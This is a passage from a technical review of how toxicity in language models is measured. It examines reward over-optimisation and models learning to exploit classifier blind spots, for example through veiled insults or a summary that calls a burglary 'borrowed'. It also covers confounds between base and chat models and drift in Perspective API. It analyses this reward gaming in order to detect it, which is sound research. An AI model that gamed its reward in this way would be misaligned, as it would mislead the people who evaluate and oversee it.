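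Fernando also compared the rewards for 20 test conversations before and after training. The reward rose for 8 and fell for 12. In one conversation, two people come home and realise that someone has broken in. The untrained model's summary mentioned the break-in. After training, the summary said they found a television, a stereo and other items "borrowed", and the reward rose from 2.14 to 2.34. Ten training steps are too few to attribute the change to PPO, but the example shows that this reward can rise while a summary becomes less accurate.

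### How training can exploit the classifier's mistakes

The PPO objective from the first section has a known best solution. It multiplies each completion's original probability by *e*^(r/β), then rescales the results so they add up to 1. Completions with equal rewards therefore keep their original relative probabilities.

Suppose a base model writes blunt insults 8% of the time and veiled insults 2% of the time. An invented classifier recognises the blunt ones but can't tell veiled insults from harmless text. With β at 1, the best solution is:

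| Completion | Before training | Reward | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt insult | 8% | −1 | 0.16% |
| Veiled insult | 2% | 3 | 2.17% |
| Harmless | 90% | 3 | 97.67% |

True toxicity falls from 10% to about 2.3%, but veiled insults become slightly more common, and the classifier's true positive rate (TPR) drops from 80% to 7%. As a result, the classifier would show a 98% reduction in toxicity when the real reduction is 77%.

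The gap can be much larger if the model learns to replace blunt insults with veiled ones. In the next example, true toxicity falls only from 10% to 8%, while the true positive rate falls from 80% to 30% and the false positive rate stays at 5%.

| Per 1,000 completions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Truly toxic | 100 | 80 |
| Toxic and flagged | 80 | 24 |
| Toxic and missed | 20 | 56 |
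| Harmless but flagged | 45 | 46 |
| Total flagged | 125 (12.5%) | 70 (7.0%) |

The flagged share falls by 44% and true toxicity by 20%. If the true positive rate had stayed at 80%, the classifier would have flagged 11% of the completions after training. So 1.5 percentage points of the 5.5-point fall come from lower toxicity, and the other 4 come from toxic text that the classifier now misses.

The correction for classifier errors from the previous section makes the problem worse if the researcher reuses the original error rates. It gives a true rate of 2.7% after training, which would be a 73% reduction. With a TPR of 30%, the same formula gives the correct rate of 8%.

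### How reward over-optimisation develops

Reward over-optimisation occurs when training keeps raising a learned reward after the quality it is meant to measure has stopped improving. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so they instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, to label 100,000 comparisons between responses. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of these comparisons, optimised a language model against each proxy, and tracked both the proxy's score and the gold model's score.

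The proxy score kept rising as optimisation continued, while the gold score rose at first and later fell. Gao and colleagues found this with PPO and with best-of-*n* sampling, which generates *n* responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They fitted these formulas to the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

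Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The value of α reflects the early gains, and β reflects how quickly over-optimisation erodes them. (This β has nothing to do with the penalty in the PPO objective, and each formula has its own α and β.)

If α = 1 and β = 0.25 in best-of-*n* sampling, the gold score starts at 0, reaches 0.75 at *d* = 1 and peaks at 1 when *d* = 2, which takes about 148 responses per prompt. It then falls to 0.75 at *d* = 3 and to 0 at *d* = 4. A researcher who graded the model with the proxy would probably see an improvement at each of these points, including *d* = 4, where the model is no better than at the start.

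Larger proxies and more training data improved gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. The size of the language model made little difference to over-optimisation. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues considered whether random noise in the proxy could explain the results. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance. The true score then rises by half a point on average for each one-point rise in the proxy score. Such noise exaggerates progress but never makes the true score fall. The fall in the experiments therefore needs another explanation, such as noise that doesn't fit these assumptions or systematic errors in the proxy that the language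 model learns to exploit.

These experiments concerned general preferences, and the gold model was a learned model, so they don't show when over-optimisation would begin with a toxicity classifier. It could begin earlier, because Gao and colleagues trained their proxies on the language model's own responses, whereas many toxicity classifiers were trained mainly on comments people wrote online. Training a language model against such a classifier can more easily lead to text unlike the classifier's training data.

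Avoiding a separate reward model doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Rafailov and colleagues that found the same rise and fall with direct preference methods. Researchers who use a toxicity classifier to choose the preferred and rejected responses for DPO therefore still need to check for this pattern.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* defines over-optimisation more strictly, as the stage at which a higher proxy reward means a lower true reward. By that definition, the example in which toxicity falls from 10% to 8% isn't over-optimisation, since the model did improve. The measured reduction would still be more than twice the real one.

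### Building a less biased reward

If a classifier wrongly treats the names of minority groups as evidence of toxicity, a model trained against it may learn to avoid mentioning those groups. Faal and Schmitt tried to prevent this in *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*. They trained their reward model on six tasks, which covered detecting toxicity, identifying its type, and detecting mentions of identity groups. The model trained for two passes through the data on every task except toxicity detection, then for three more on all six. The idea is that a model that can represent identity separately from toxicity will confuse the two less often.

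One study trained GPT-2 with PPO, using a classifier's toxicity output as the reward. It set aside 2,000 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts for testing, generated 20 completions per prompt, and scored them with Perspective API instead of the reward classifier.

| Prompts | Expected maximum toxicity, before | After | Toxicity probability, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
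| Toxic | 0.642 | 0.174 | 70.0% | 4.0% |
| Non-toxic | 0.357 | 0.118 | 23.4% | 0.5% |

These large reductions were measured with a different scorer, so they are stronger evidence than Hugging Face's. Faal and Schmitt also tested prompts from BOLD, a dataset of sentence openings that mention particular groups. Toxicity probability fell from 45% to 1.8% on prompts mentioning African Americans, from 37% to 3.4% for Asian Americans, and from 45% to 2.0% for religious groups.

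It is less clear whether the extra tasks made the reward less biased. The comparison included plain GPT-2 and three other detoxification methods, but no model trained by PPO with an ordinary toxicity classifier, so the improvement could come from PPO alone. A model that changed the subject whenever a religion was mentioned would also have scored well. The perplexity results give some reason for concern. Perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, rose from 71 to 95 on religious prompts but changed by less than 10% for every other group.

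Perspective API was also not fully independent of the reward model. Jigsaw built it and published the comments and labels that Faal and Schmitt used for their reward model, so the two classifiers may well share some mistakes.

### One classifier for labels, training data and grades

The same classifier can also influence a model long before preference training begins. Hartmann and colleagues found 29 papers that used Perspective API to filter training data. Typically, developers score a large collection of text and remove whatever the classifier flags before training the base model. Researchers have also used the API's scores as labels for training other classifiers and detoxification methods, then graded the results with the same API.

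Suppose Perspective API labels a harmless phrase toxic, and a model detoxified using the API's labels learns to avoid the phrase. If the API also grades the model's completions, avoiding the phrase improves the score without making the completions any less toxic.

Filtering can hide mistakes too. In the sample of tweets Welbl and colleagues scored, a threshold of 0.5 would remove tweets in African-American English at nearly twice the rate of those in white-aligned English. A model trained on the remaining text would see less of the dialect and probably write it less often. Perspective API would then flag fewer completions in that dialect, and the lower score wouldn't show that the model had lost some of it.

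Comparing the model before and after preference training avoids part of this problem. Both versions start from the same filtered data, so the filtering can't by itself explain a difference between them. But using the classifier again as the reward could explain one, because only the later version has learned from the classifier's scores.

Hartmann and colleagues argue that whoever builds a measuring tool should keep it separate from the systems it evaluates. They acknowledge that their evidence for the wider loop is mostly qualitative, and they haven't measured how much of the reported progress on toxicity comes from shared mistakes. For new evaluations, they recommend human labels where possible, and otherwise openly available classifiers with well-calibrated scores.

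### What the usual remedies miss

The penalty for drifting from the starting model limits how far PPO can go to raise the reward. But it applies to every change, good or bad, and some harmful changes are small. If the earlier model, which writes blunt insults 8% of the time and veiled ones 2% of the time, replaced every blunt insult with a veiled one, the KL divergence would be only 0.1 × log 5, or about 0.16. Faal and Schmitt allowed a divergence of 18. The model would be just as toxic as before, but a classifier that recognised only blunt insults would detect none of the toxicity.

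Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked much like stopping training early. At a given distance from the starting model, it raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings. Stopping early can still be useful if the decision to stop is based on something other than the reward.

Fluency checks catch a different failure, in which a model earns a good toxicity score by writing repetitive or meaningless text. Hugging Face found that its largest models could easily collapse in training if they learned too fast. Unusually high perplexity can reveal some of this damage, but repetitive text may have low perplexity. Perplexity can also miss a veiled insult or a summary in which burglars "borrow" a television, because neither is necessarily hard to predict. Hugging Face also recommends comparing the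 diversity and fairness of the outputs, which could show whether a model has stopped writing about certain groups.

The easiest way to test whether a model is exploiting the reward is to score its outputs with a held-out classifier, as Hu and colleagues did in their 2026 experiment with GPT-Neo 2.7B. Scoring several checkpoints with both classifiers is more informative than scoring only the final model. If the reward classifier's scores keep improving while the held-out classifier's level off, the model may be learning to exploit the reward classifier's mistakes. Even if the two agree, both could be missing the same veiled insults. If researchers use the held-out classifier to choose a checkpoint, they need another one to score the final result.

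Human ratings can reveal mistakes that all the classifiers share, although a small sample won't measure a small change in toxicity. Suppose people label 500 random completions from each version in the example where true toxicity falls from 10% to 8%. They would find about 50 toxic completions before training and 40 after, a difference that could easily be chance. But the classifier would have flagged about 40 of the 50 before training and 12 of the 40 after. That drop, from 80% to 30%, is far too large to be chance, so the sample would show that the classifier's scores before and after training aren't comparable.

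## Do models score lower after preference training?

Finished chat models usually score lower than base models. In several comparisons published since 2022, the share of ordinary prompts that draw a toxic completion fell by more than three quarters. But a finished chat model has been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and often safety training, as well as preference training. Two of the studies below also scored the model after SFT. In both, without a hostile instruction, the finished model was about as toxic as either the SFT model or the base model.

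### InstructGPT: less toxic on request

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues gave GPT-3 and its further-trained versions the same 5,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and scored the completions with Perspective API. They ran the test three times, once with the bare prompt, once with an added request for a polite and respectful completion, and once with a request for an offensive one. The table gives average toxicity for the largest models, which have 175 billion parameters. InstructGPT is the PPO model that OpenAI trained with some of GPT-3's original training text mixed in to keep it from losing other abilities.

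| Model | No instruction | Asked to be respectful | Asked to be offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.231 | 0.233 | 0.285 |
| SFT | 0.211 | 0.199 | 0.256 |
| PPO | 0.228 | 0.205 | 0.427 |
| InstructGPT | 0.234 | 0.196 | 0.400 |

With no instruction, InstructGPT was no less toxic than GPT-3. The same was true of the smaller versions, where the two models' average scores differed by at most 0.002. When asked to be respectful, InstructGPT scored 16% lower than GPT-3, and when asked to be offensive, it scored 40% higher.

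The paper doesn't give standard deviations for these scores. If they were about 0.25, the standard error of an unpaired difference between two models would be about 0.005. Chance could then easily explain the gap of 0.003 with no instruction, but not the gap of 0.037 with the respectful instruction.

According to the paper's summary, InstructGPT produces about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful. If the 25% is a fall in the number of outputs above a threshold, it is compatible with a 16% fall in the average toxicity score. People who quote the 25% often leave out the respectful instruction, without which there was no reduction.

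The instruction changed InstructGPT's behaviour much more than GPT-3's or the SFT model's. InstructGPT's average differed by 0.204 between the respectful and offensive conditions, compared with 0.052 for GPT-3 and 0.057 for the SFT model. Preference training seems to have made the large models much more responsive to the user's request, whether it was for respectful or offensive text. That fits the training, since the people who supplied the preferences put helpfulness first.

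Human ratings support the main result, so it doesn't depend only on Perspective API. Labellers read completions of 1,729 of the prompts, written by three of the 175-billion-parameter models with and without the respectful instruction. They rated how toxic each completion was, how toxic it was relative to what they expected from the prompt, and how well it continued the prompt. They found InstructGPT less toxic than GPT-3 with the respectful instruction and about as toxic without it. All the models were less toxic than the labellers expected from the prompts.

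The labellers rated the SFT model the least toxic, but they also thought its completions followed least well from the prompts, and they liked them least overall. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it often wrote very short or degenerate text, which would make its low toxicity score less impressive.

The automatic test used one completion per prompt at temperature zero and cut it off at the first line break, so it measured only each model's most likely opening. The results are weak evidence of how often the models would produce something abusive in ordinary use, where sampling is random and replies run to several paragraphs.

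### Four open models, scored at every stage

In 2024, Li and colleagues ran the cleanest published test of the preference step. They trained three sizes of Pythia (1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters) and Llama 7B on about 100,000 examples from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses. For each model, they first ran SFT on the responses that people had chosen, then applied PPO and DPO separately to the resulting SFT model. Any difference between the SFT model and the PPO or DPO version therefore comes from the preference step.

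The tests paired toxic and non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts with two system prompts, one asking for moral behaviour and one inviting toxicity. In all four settings, toxicity again rose slightly after SFT and then fell, leaving little net change.

The training did not change the models' toxicity scores, but it had large effects on other measures. Averaged over the four models and both methods, agreement with stereotypes rose by 150%, accuracy on a test of truthfulness fell by 25%, and the models became 31% better at recognising immoral actions. The training was therefore strong enough to change the models, even though the learning rates for the two largest were only 2 × 10⁻⁸, fifty times lower than the rate Li and colleagues used for SFT on the smallest.

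Li and colleagues think this comes from the training data. SFT teaches the model to imitate the chosen responses, 5.7% of which had a toxicity score above 0.5. PPO and DPO also use the rejected responses, 8.6% of which scored above 0.5, so comparing the two sets pushes the model away from toxicity. That push may not outweigh the effect of imitating the toxic chosen responses.

A rough calculation shows how weak that push is. If the toxicity of one response in a pair is independent of the toxicity of the other, about 13% of pairs contain exactly one toxic response, and people chose the toxic one in about two-fifths of those. The other 87% of pairs provide no direct signal about toxicity. The reward model used in PPO also matched people's preferences on only 69% of new examples, compared with 50% for guessing.

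The explanation is plausible, but Li and colleagues didn't test it by removing the toxic chosen responses and retraining. They did estimate how much individual training examples contributed to the changes, using a method that approximates retraining. Those estimates can suggest which examples to remove, but they don't show how removing them would affect toxicity.

The result may not carry over to current models. Li and colleagues expected similar trends in larger models, but the largest they tested had 7 billion parameters. The result also concerns only one dataset, with no separate data or reward for safety. Still, it shows that a model can go through a standard RLHF procedure, on data partly collected to make models harmless, without becoming measurably less toxic.

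### Chat models against base models

The large reductions come from comparisons between base models and released chat models. *DecodingTrust* tested three sizes of GPT-3 and the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with 25 completions per prompt. These are the results for Davinci, the largest GPT-3 model, and the two chat models.

| Model | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Expected maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Expected maximum toxicity, toxic prompts |
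|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Davinci | 31% | 100% | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.2% | 32% | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4 | 0.3% | 31% | 0.11 | 0.38 |

GPT-4 produced a toxic completion for about four of the 1,200 non-toxic prompts (0.3%), compared with about 370 (31%) for Davinci. Sampling error cannot plausibly explain a difference that large. When the models were told to be offensive, however, GPT-4 scored higher for toxicity than any of the GPT-3 models.

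The chat models did less well on the toxic prompts. Each still produced at least one toxic completion for nearly a third of them, and GPT-4 did no better than GPT-3.5. As noted earlier, the way these prompts were chosen also put GPT-3 at a disadvantage.

*Llama 2* (Touvron and colleagues, 2023) reports an even larger fall. On prompts from ToxiGen, a classifier trained on the same dataset flagged 24.6% of completions from the 70-billion-parameter base model and 0.01% of those from the chat version. This doesn't conflict with the result from Li and colleagues, because Meta trained the chat models specifically for safety, with examples of safe responses and a separate reward model for safety. However, the classifier had learned from short statements about minority groups, and a chat model's replies may look quite unlike them. The 0.01% rate is therefore better evidence that the chat models rarely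 wrote recognisable hate than that they almost never wrote anything toxic.

In the broadest comparison, Jain and colleagues (2024) tested 62 models on a sample of 5,000 prompts per language from PolygloToxicityPrompts, with ten completions per prompt. They sorted the models into base, instruction-tuned and preference-tuned groups. Base models had an average toxicity of 0.281, and the other two groups scored lower. The researchers report the differences as Cohen's *d*, which divides the gap between two averages by the standard deviation of the scores. It was 0.40 between base and instruction-tuned models, 0.43 between base and preference-tuned models, and only 0.02 between the two tuned groups.

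If the standard deviation was about 0.2, a *d* of 0.43 corresponds to a fall from 0.28 to roughly 0.19, and a *d* of 0.02 to a difference of 0.004. Even the smaller difference was statistically significant (*p* < 0.001) because there were so many completions, but nobody would notice it.

The data don't quite support the conclusion that instruction tuning accounts for the whole reduction in toxicity and preference training adds nothing. The two groups contain different models from different developers, so a preference-tuned model in one group usually has no counterpart in the other that differs only in the preference step. The group averages also hide a wide range. Two of Meta's Llama 2 chat models had the lowest scores, at 0.078 and 0.088, well below their group's average. This independent test, which used different prompts and a different classifier, thus matches Meta's finding that those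 models produce unusually little toxic text.

Jain and colleagues also compared four preference methods, PPO, DPO and the newer KTO and IPO, on models trained with the same data. The models had about 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters. Toxicity differed little between methods (*d* below 0.1), and the researchers suggest that the method may matter less than the data. This comparison can't show that preference training has no effect, since all four methods could lower toxicity by the same amount.

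### A more recent comparison

Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with their instruction-tuned versions, using the prompts from *DecodingTrust*. The tuned versions gave toxic completions to far fewer of the non-toxic prompts, as the table in the section on prompts shows. The average score of the worst completion on those prompts fell by a smaller proportion, from 0.35 to 0.22 for Llama and from 0.35 to 0.19 for Mistral. On toxic prompts, it fell from 0.84 to 0.56 for Llama and from 0.86 to 0.66 for Mistral.

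The paper's toxicity probabilities are almost certainly shares of prompts, as in the earlier studies. The paper defines them as average scores, which can't be right, as noted above. *DecodingTrust* has 1,200 non-toxic prompts, and all seven percentages the paper gives for such prompts correspond to a whole number out of 1,200. For example, 20.33% is 244 prompts and 2.58% is 31.

A drop from 244 prompts to 31 is far too large to be chance, which makes the decreases easier to trust. They still can't be compared with the figures in *DecodingTrust*, because Zhang and colleagues don't report the number of completions per prompt, and toxicity probability depends heavily on it.

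The drops in toxicity can't be attributed to preference training alone. Meta used both SFT and DPO to produce the Llama 3.1 instruction models. Mistral AI described its first Mistral 7B Instruct as a fine-tune on public instruction datasets, with no preference step, but Zhang and colleagues don't specify which version they used. If they used the first, their Mistral result shows that instruction tuning alone can remove most of the toxic completions on ordinary prompts.

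*Multilingual Refusal Alignment* (2026), discussed earlier, found that extra safety training on an already aligned Llama model lowered its Italian attack success rate on one prompt set and raised it on another. The reductions from base model to chat model are large and also appear in newer models, but small improvements from further training seem to depend on the test.

### What the preference data asked for

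Differences in training data are probably the main reason for the disagreement. InstructGPT's labellers put helpfulness first, and the dataset used by Li and colleagues favoured less toxic text only slightly, so neither training run strongly discouraged toxicity. Meta's did, and its chat models had the largest reduction.

No study described here has tested this directly by training the same base model separately on general and safety preferences, with everything else held constant. In the comparison across developers, the base model, the amount of data and the methods all differ. Still, different preference methods gave similar results when the data were held constant, which suggests the same conclusion.

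The source of the preferences may also matter. Jain and colleagues compared two models derived from Google's Gemma 7B, one trained on human preferences and the other on preferences from an AI model. The model trained on AI preferences was less toxic in English but more toxic in the other languages. Both models were trained only on English preferences, so the English result is more relevant.

But the researchers point out that an AI judge's toxicity ratings may be closer to Perspective API's than people's ratings are. If so, AI feedback could lower the score partly by training the model to satisfy a similar judge. The two models also came from different developers who used different training recipes, so it is hard to attribute either result to the feedback.

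### SFT or the preference step?

The table splits the total change in toxicity for the 175-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT into two parts: the change from the base model to the SFT model, and the change from the SFT model to the final model. A minus sign means that toxicity fell.

| Condition | From GPT-3 to SFT | From SFT to InstructGPT | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | −0.020 | +0.023 | +0.003 |
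| Asked to be respectful | −0.034 | −0.003 | −0.037 |
| Asked to be offensive | −0.029 | +0.144 | +0.115 |

On respectful prompts, InstructGPT scored 16% lower for toxicity than GPT-3, but most of that reduction was already present in the SFT model, which had learned only from example responses. Someone who compared only GPT-3 and InstructGPT might therefore credit the reduction to human feedback.

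Without an instruction, SFT lowered InstructGPT's toxicity and the next training step raised it again. Li and colleagues found the opposite: toxicity rose after SFT and fell after PPO or DPO. The difference may come from the examples used for SFT. InstructGPT's were written by paid labellers, who had little reason to be abusive. Li and colleagues used responses from a language model, which people had only preferred to something worse.

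Part of the rise after SFT in InstructGPT also came from mixing in GPT-3's original training text, which exposed the models to ordinary web writing again, rather than from preferences. Without this text, the PPO models averaged 0.213, 0.214 and 0.228, from smallest to largest. With it, they averaged 0.228, 0.227 and 0.234. The added text therefore accounts for half or more of the rise in the two smaller sizes.

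Ouyang and colleagues started PPO from separate supervised models, not the SFT model in the table. They trained these models for two passes through the demonstrations, with 10% pretraining text mixed in. The models may have been less polite, or just less terse, than the SFT model in the table, so the split between the two steps is only approximate.

### Different base models

*DecodingTrust* compared different models rather than one model before and after preference training. GPT-4 is a separate model from GPT-3 Davinci, and GPT-3.5 differs from Davinci in more than preference training. Part of the fall in toxicity scores could therefore come from differences between the base models.

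Zhang and colleagues' results show how much the choice of base model can affect the comparison. They also tested Bloom 7B, a multilingual base model, which gave toxic completions to 10.3% of non-toxic prompts, half the share for base Llama. Mistral 7B Instruct gave toxic completions to 78% fewer non-toxic prompts than Mistral's own base model, but only 55% fewer than Bloom.

The ranking reverses on expected maximum toxicity. On non-toxic prompts, the unaligned Bloom scored 0.09, about half the 0.19 scored by the aligned Mistral 7B Instruct. Bloom's score is suspiciously low. The 10.3% of prompts with a score of at least 0.5 must contribute more than 0.05 of it, so almost all the other completions would have to score near zero. The 0.09 may be an error, or Bloom may have written very little for many of the prompts.

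Differences in model size can also distort the comparison. In the Pythia family, where every size is trained on the same data, Jain and colleagues found that models with at least a billion parameters were more toxic than the smallest one, which has 70 million (*d* of at least 0.3). This difference is nearly as large as the one they found between base and preference-tuned models. A researcher who compared a small base model with a large aligned one could therefore miss much of the improvement from preference training. Toxicity levelled off above about 2.8 billion parameters, so size matters less in comparisons among larger models.

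### Instructions and chat format

Chat models usually receive more guidance than base models in these tests. *DecodingTrust* gave the chat models a system prompt and a request to continue an unfinished sentence, but gave GPT-3 only the unfinished sentence. In the InstructGPT results, adding one sentence asking for respect lowered InstructGPT's average from 0.234 to 0.196 but left GPT-3's unchanged. If researchers had given the added sentence to InstructGPT alone, they would have measured a reduction that didn't exist when both models received the bare prompt.

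The system prompt in *DecodingTrust* mentioned helpfulness but not respect, so its effect was probably smaller. A change of this kind is also unlikely to have reduced 31% to 0.3%. But we can't tell from the study how much of the reduction would have remained if the chat models had received the bare sentences.

Li and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same wording at every stage. Their more favourable system prompt asked the models to align with human morals, but toxicity still didn't fall overall. By contrast, even the 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT scored lower for toxicity than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful (0.179 against 0.211). A general appeal to morality may be a weaker cue than a direct request for polite wording, or InstructGPT may have learned more about how to respond to such a cue from the demonstrations written for it.

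A chat service may also filter responses outside the model, for example by blocking those that a separate classifier flags. Users then see less toxic text even if training had no effect on the model. Jain and colleagues turned off the available safety settings when they tested GPT-3.5 Turbo so that their scores would reflect the model. Someone testing a commercial chat service through its ordinary interface may not be able to do that.

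### Refusals

An aligned model can avoid toxic text by refusing to continue the prompt. In *DecodingTrust*, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 occasionally declined toxic prompts with a fixed reply that the prompt contained offensive language. A classifier correctly gives such polite refusals low toxicity scores, but the average then reflects how often the model refuses as well as how toxic its continuations are. Suppose a base model writes toxic completions for 10% of prompts, and the aligned version refuses half of all prompts at random and otherwise behaves the same. Its rate falls to 5%, even though the continuations it does write are as toxic as before.

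*DecodingTrust* also has evidence that refusals can make completions less toxic when prompts are more toxic. The researchers used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write two new sets of toxic prompts, with average toxicity scores of 0.92 and 0.96, compared with 0.76 for the toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. The GPT-3 models were slightly more toxic on the new prompts, but the chat models were much less toxic. GPT-3.5's toxicity probability fell from 32% to 7% on one new set and 13% on the other, while GPT-4's fell from 31% to 17% and 19%.

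The researchers suspect that the more offensive prompts triggered more refusals. If they are right, a chat model can look safer on a test of the most offensive prompts than on a test of milder ones. The reduction in toxicity relative to GPT-3 would also look larger, so more offensive prompts don't necessarily give a more conservative estimate.

A single response can also both comply and refuse. Zhang and colleagues quote one that starts by completing the prompt's insult and ends with a refusal to engage with that kind of language and a request to try again. Counting refusals by stock phrases would include this response, even though it contains the abuse. Researchers need to score the whole response and count refusals separately.

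Reporting toxicity among only the responses that aren't refusals also helps. This figure is also biased, because models rarely refuse prompts at random. If a model mostly refuses the worst prompts, its remaining responses will look less toxic just because they follow milder ones. Comparing both models on only the prompts that the aligned model answered removes most of this advantage.

### Length and sampling

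The published tests stopped the models at different points. Ouyang and colleagues cut completions at the first line break, Li and colleagues allowed 50 tokens, and Jain and colleagues allowed 512. A short limit can make chat models look less toxic, because they often begin with a sentence about the task before they continue the text. If that sentence takes 20 of the 50 tokens, the chat model has 30 left in which it could write something toxic, compared with the base model's 50. A long limit can have the opposite effect, because base models may move on to another subject while a chat model writes a full answer.

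A model can also score low because its output is very short, which might be the case for the SFT version of InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues would have had no reason to suspect this from Perspective API's scores alone. They learned of it because they also asked people whether the completions made sense as continuations and which ones they preferred.

Worst-case scores, which *DecodingTrust* and some other studies report, can also fall merely because training makes a model's completions more alike. This effect is unlikely to explain a fall as large as the one between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Even if GPT-4 had given 25 identical completions for every prompt, about 0.3% of its completions would have been toxic. GPT-3's toxicity probability of 31% means that 31% of prompts had at least one toxic completion in 25, so at least 1.2% of its completions were toxic. The share of toxic completions therefore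 fell by at least about 75%, and possibly by much more.

### Designs that isolate preference training

A study can attribute a change in toxicity score to preference training only if it uses the same base model before and after, and also scores the SFT model that preference training started from. Few published comparisons do both.

| Comparison | Same base model? | SFT model scored too? | What a difference in toxicity reflects |
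|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Yes | Yes | The preference step |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Yes | Yes, but not PPO's exact starting point | Roughly the preference step |
| Touvron and colleagues | Yes | No | All the training after the base model |
| Zhang and colleagues, two pairs | Yes | No | All the training after the base model |
| Jain and colleagues, model groups | Mostly not | Not for each model | Many differences between the groups |
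| *DecodingTrust* | No | No | Everything that changed between the models, plus the format |

Even the design used by Li and colleagues doesn't rule out that some of the change after SFT would have happened with more training of any kind, since PPO and DPO both train the model further. A useful control would continue SFT on the chosen responses for about as long as the preference step lasts. If DPO lowers toxicity and the control doesn't, the rejected responses must have contributed to the drop.

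Repeating the training also matters, because reinforcement learning can give different results when only the random seed changes. Sampling new completions from one trained model doesn't capture that variation. Three or more training runs per condition would give a rough estimate of it. This takes a lot of compute for large models but is feasible for models of the size Li and colleagues used.

The most informative next experiment would train two copies of one SFT model, one on preferences that reward general helpfulness and the other on preferences that specifically penalise toxic language. Both copies and the original SFT model would then complete the same prompts in the same format, with and without a request to be respectful. This would show whether the preference data explain why some changes in toxicity are negligible and others very large, and whether training against toxicity lowers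 it by default or only when the prompt asks for respect, as with InstructGPT.

A company choosing between two chat models doesn't need a design like this, because it only wants to know how toxic each one is in the form its customers will use, including the system prompt and any filters. Differences in the base model or the SFT data aren't confounds for that purpose, since the company is choosing between whole systems. But the result isn't evidence that preference training caused any difference in toxicity.

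## What happens to the results when the classifier changes or is withdrawn?

Perspective API produced many of the scores in the previous section, including those for InstructGPT in 2022 and for 62 models in 2024. Jigsaw, which runs the API, can retrain the classifier at any time, so scores from different dates are hard to compare. It will close the API at the end of 2026, and after that nobody will be able to check the scores by running the classifier again.

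### Silent retraining

Researchers can't choose which version of Perspective API's classifier they use. Jigsaw posts some updates in an online group but has said it can't announce every one.

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured how changes to the classifier affect toxicity scores. In February 2023 they rescored RealToxicityPrompts, which Gehman and colleagues had scored by September 2020. The number of prompts scoring above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676, although the texts were the same. The paper puts the fall at 49%, though its own counts give 46%. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went from non-toxic to toxic.

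Many of the changes look like corrections. The older version gave 0.84 to "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" and 0.87 to a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club. In 2023 the same two texts scored 0.11 and 0.01. The prompts whose scores rose most contained swearwords joined to other words, such as "assloads", which the older version had missed. The newer classifier was probably better, but its scores weren't comparable with the old ones.

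Changing the classifier also changes which prompts count as toxic. The prompt set originally had 25,000 sentences in each quarter of the toxicity scale. After rescoring, 48,600 were in the lowest quarter and 5,228 in the highest. Anyone who still selects "toxic" prompts by their published scores therefore includes thousands that the later version of the classifier rated harmless. Pozzobon and colleagues found that measured toxicity fell when they rescored only the completions of five older models. It rose again when they rescored the prompts too, especially on toxic prompts, probably because that group no longer included the harmless ones.

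Scores can change within months. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM) is a benchmark that keeps adding models and had scored each model's completions when it was added. The benchmark was less than six months old when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all 37 models in April 2023. The share of toxic completions changed for 13 models, which led to 24 changes of rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 went from 10.7% to 9.0% and from 35th place to 23rd. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 stayed at 10.1% but dropped three places because other models overtook it.

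A difference of 1.7 percentage points spanned 12 places in the ranking, so many of the models were nearly tied, and a new sample of prompts might also have reordered them. The rescoring is strong evidence that the classifier changed, but weaker evidence that the original ranking misled anyone about a large difference between models.

### How a copied baseline can create or hide an improvement

Researchers often copy a baseline's toxicity score from an earlier paper instead of rescoring its completions. If the classifier has changed since then, the comparison reflects both the difference between the models and the change in the classifier.

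| Change in the classifier | Baseline, old version | Same baseline texts, new version | New model, new version | Result with copied baseline | Result with one version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags less text | 20% | 11% | 11% | 45% fall | No change |
| Flags more text | 10% | 15% | 12% | 20% rise | 20% fall |

Retraining the classifier between 2020 and 2023 lowered most toxicity scores, so baseline scores copied from that period are more likely to exaggerate an improvement than to hide one.

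UDDIA is a detoxification method that adjusts a model's word choices as it generates text. UDDIA's 2022 paper took its baseline figures from a 2021 paper. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored UDDIA's completions a few months after publication, its expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.332 to 0.236, although the text hadn't changed. The other methods' scores didn't all change by the same amount, so UDDIA looked more toxic relative to them than it had in its own paper, while models trained further on non-toxic text looked less toxic than before. UDDIA's published standing therefore depended partly on when researchers had scored the texts.

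In a before-and-after test, the researcher can avoid the problem with little extra work by generating both sets of completions first, then mixing them and scoring them together. Even an update halfway through scoring then affects both models about equally. Pozzobon and colleagues also recommend publishing the completions with their scores and the scoring date. For benchmarks that keep growing, they suggest rescoring a fixed set of texts whenever a new model is added. If those scores have changed, the earlier models need rescoring too.

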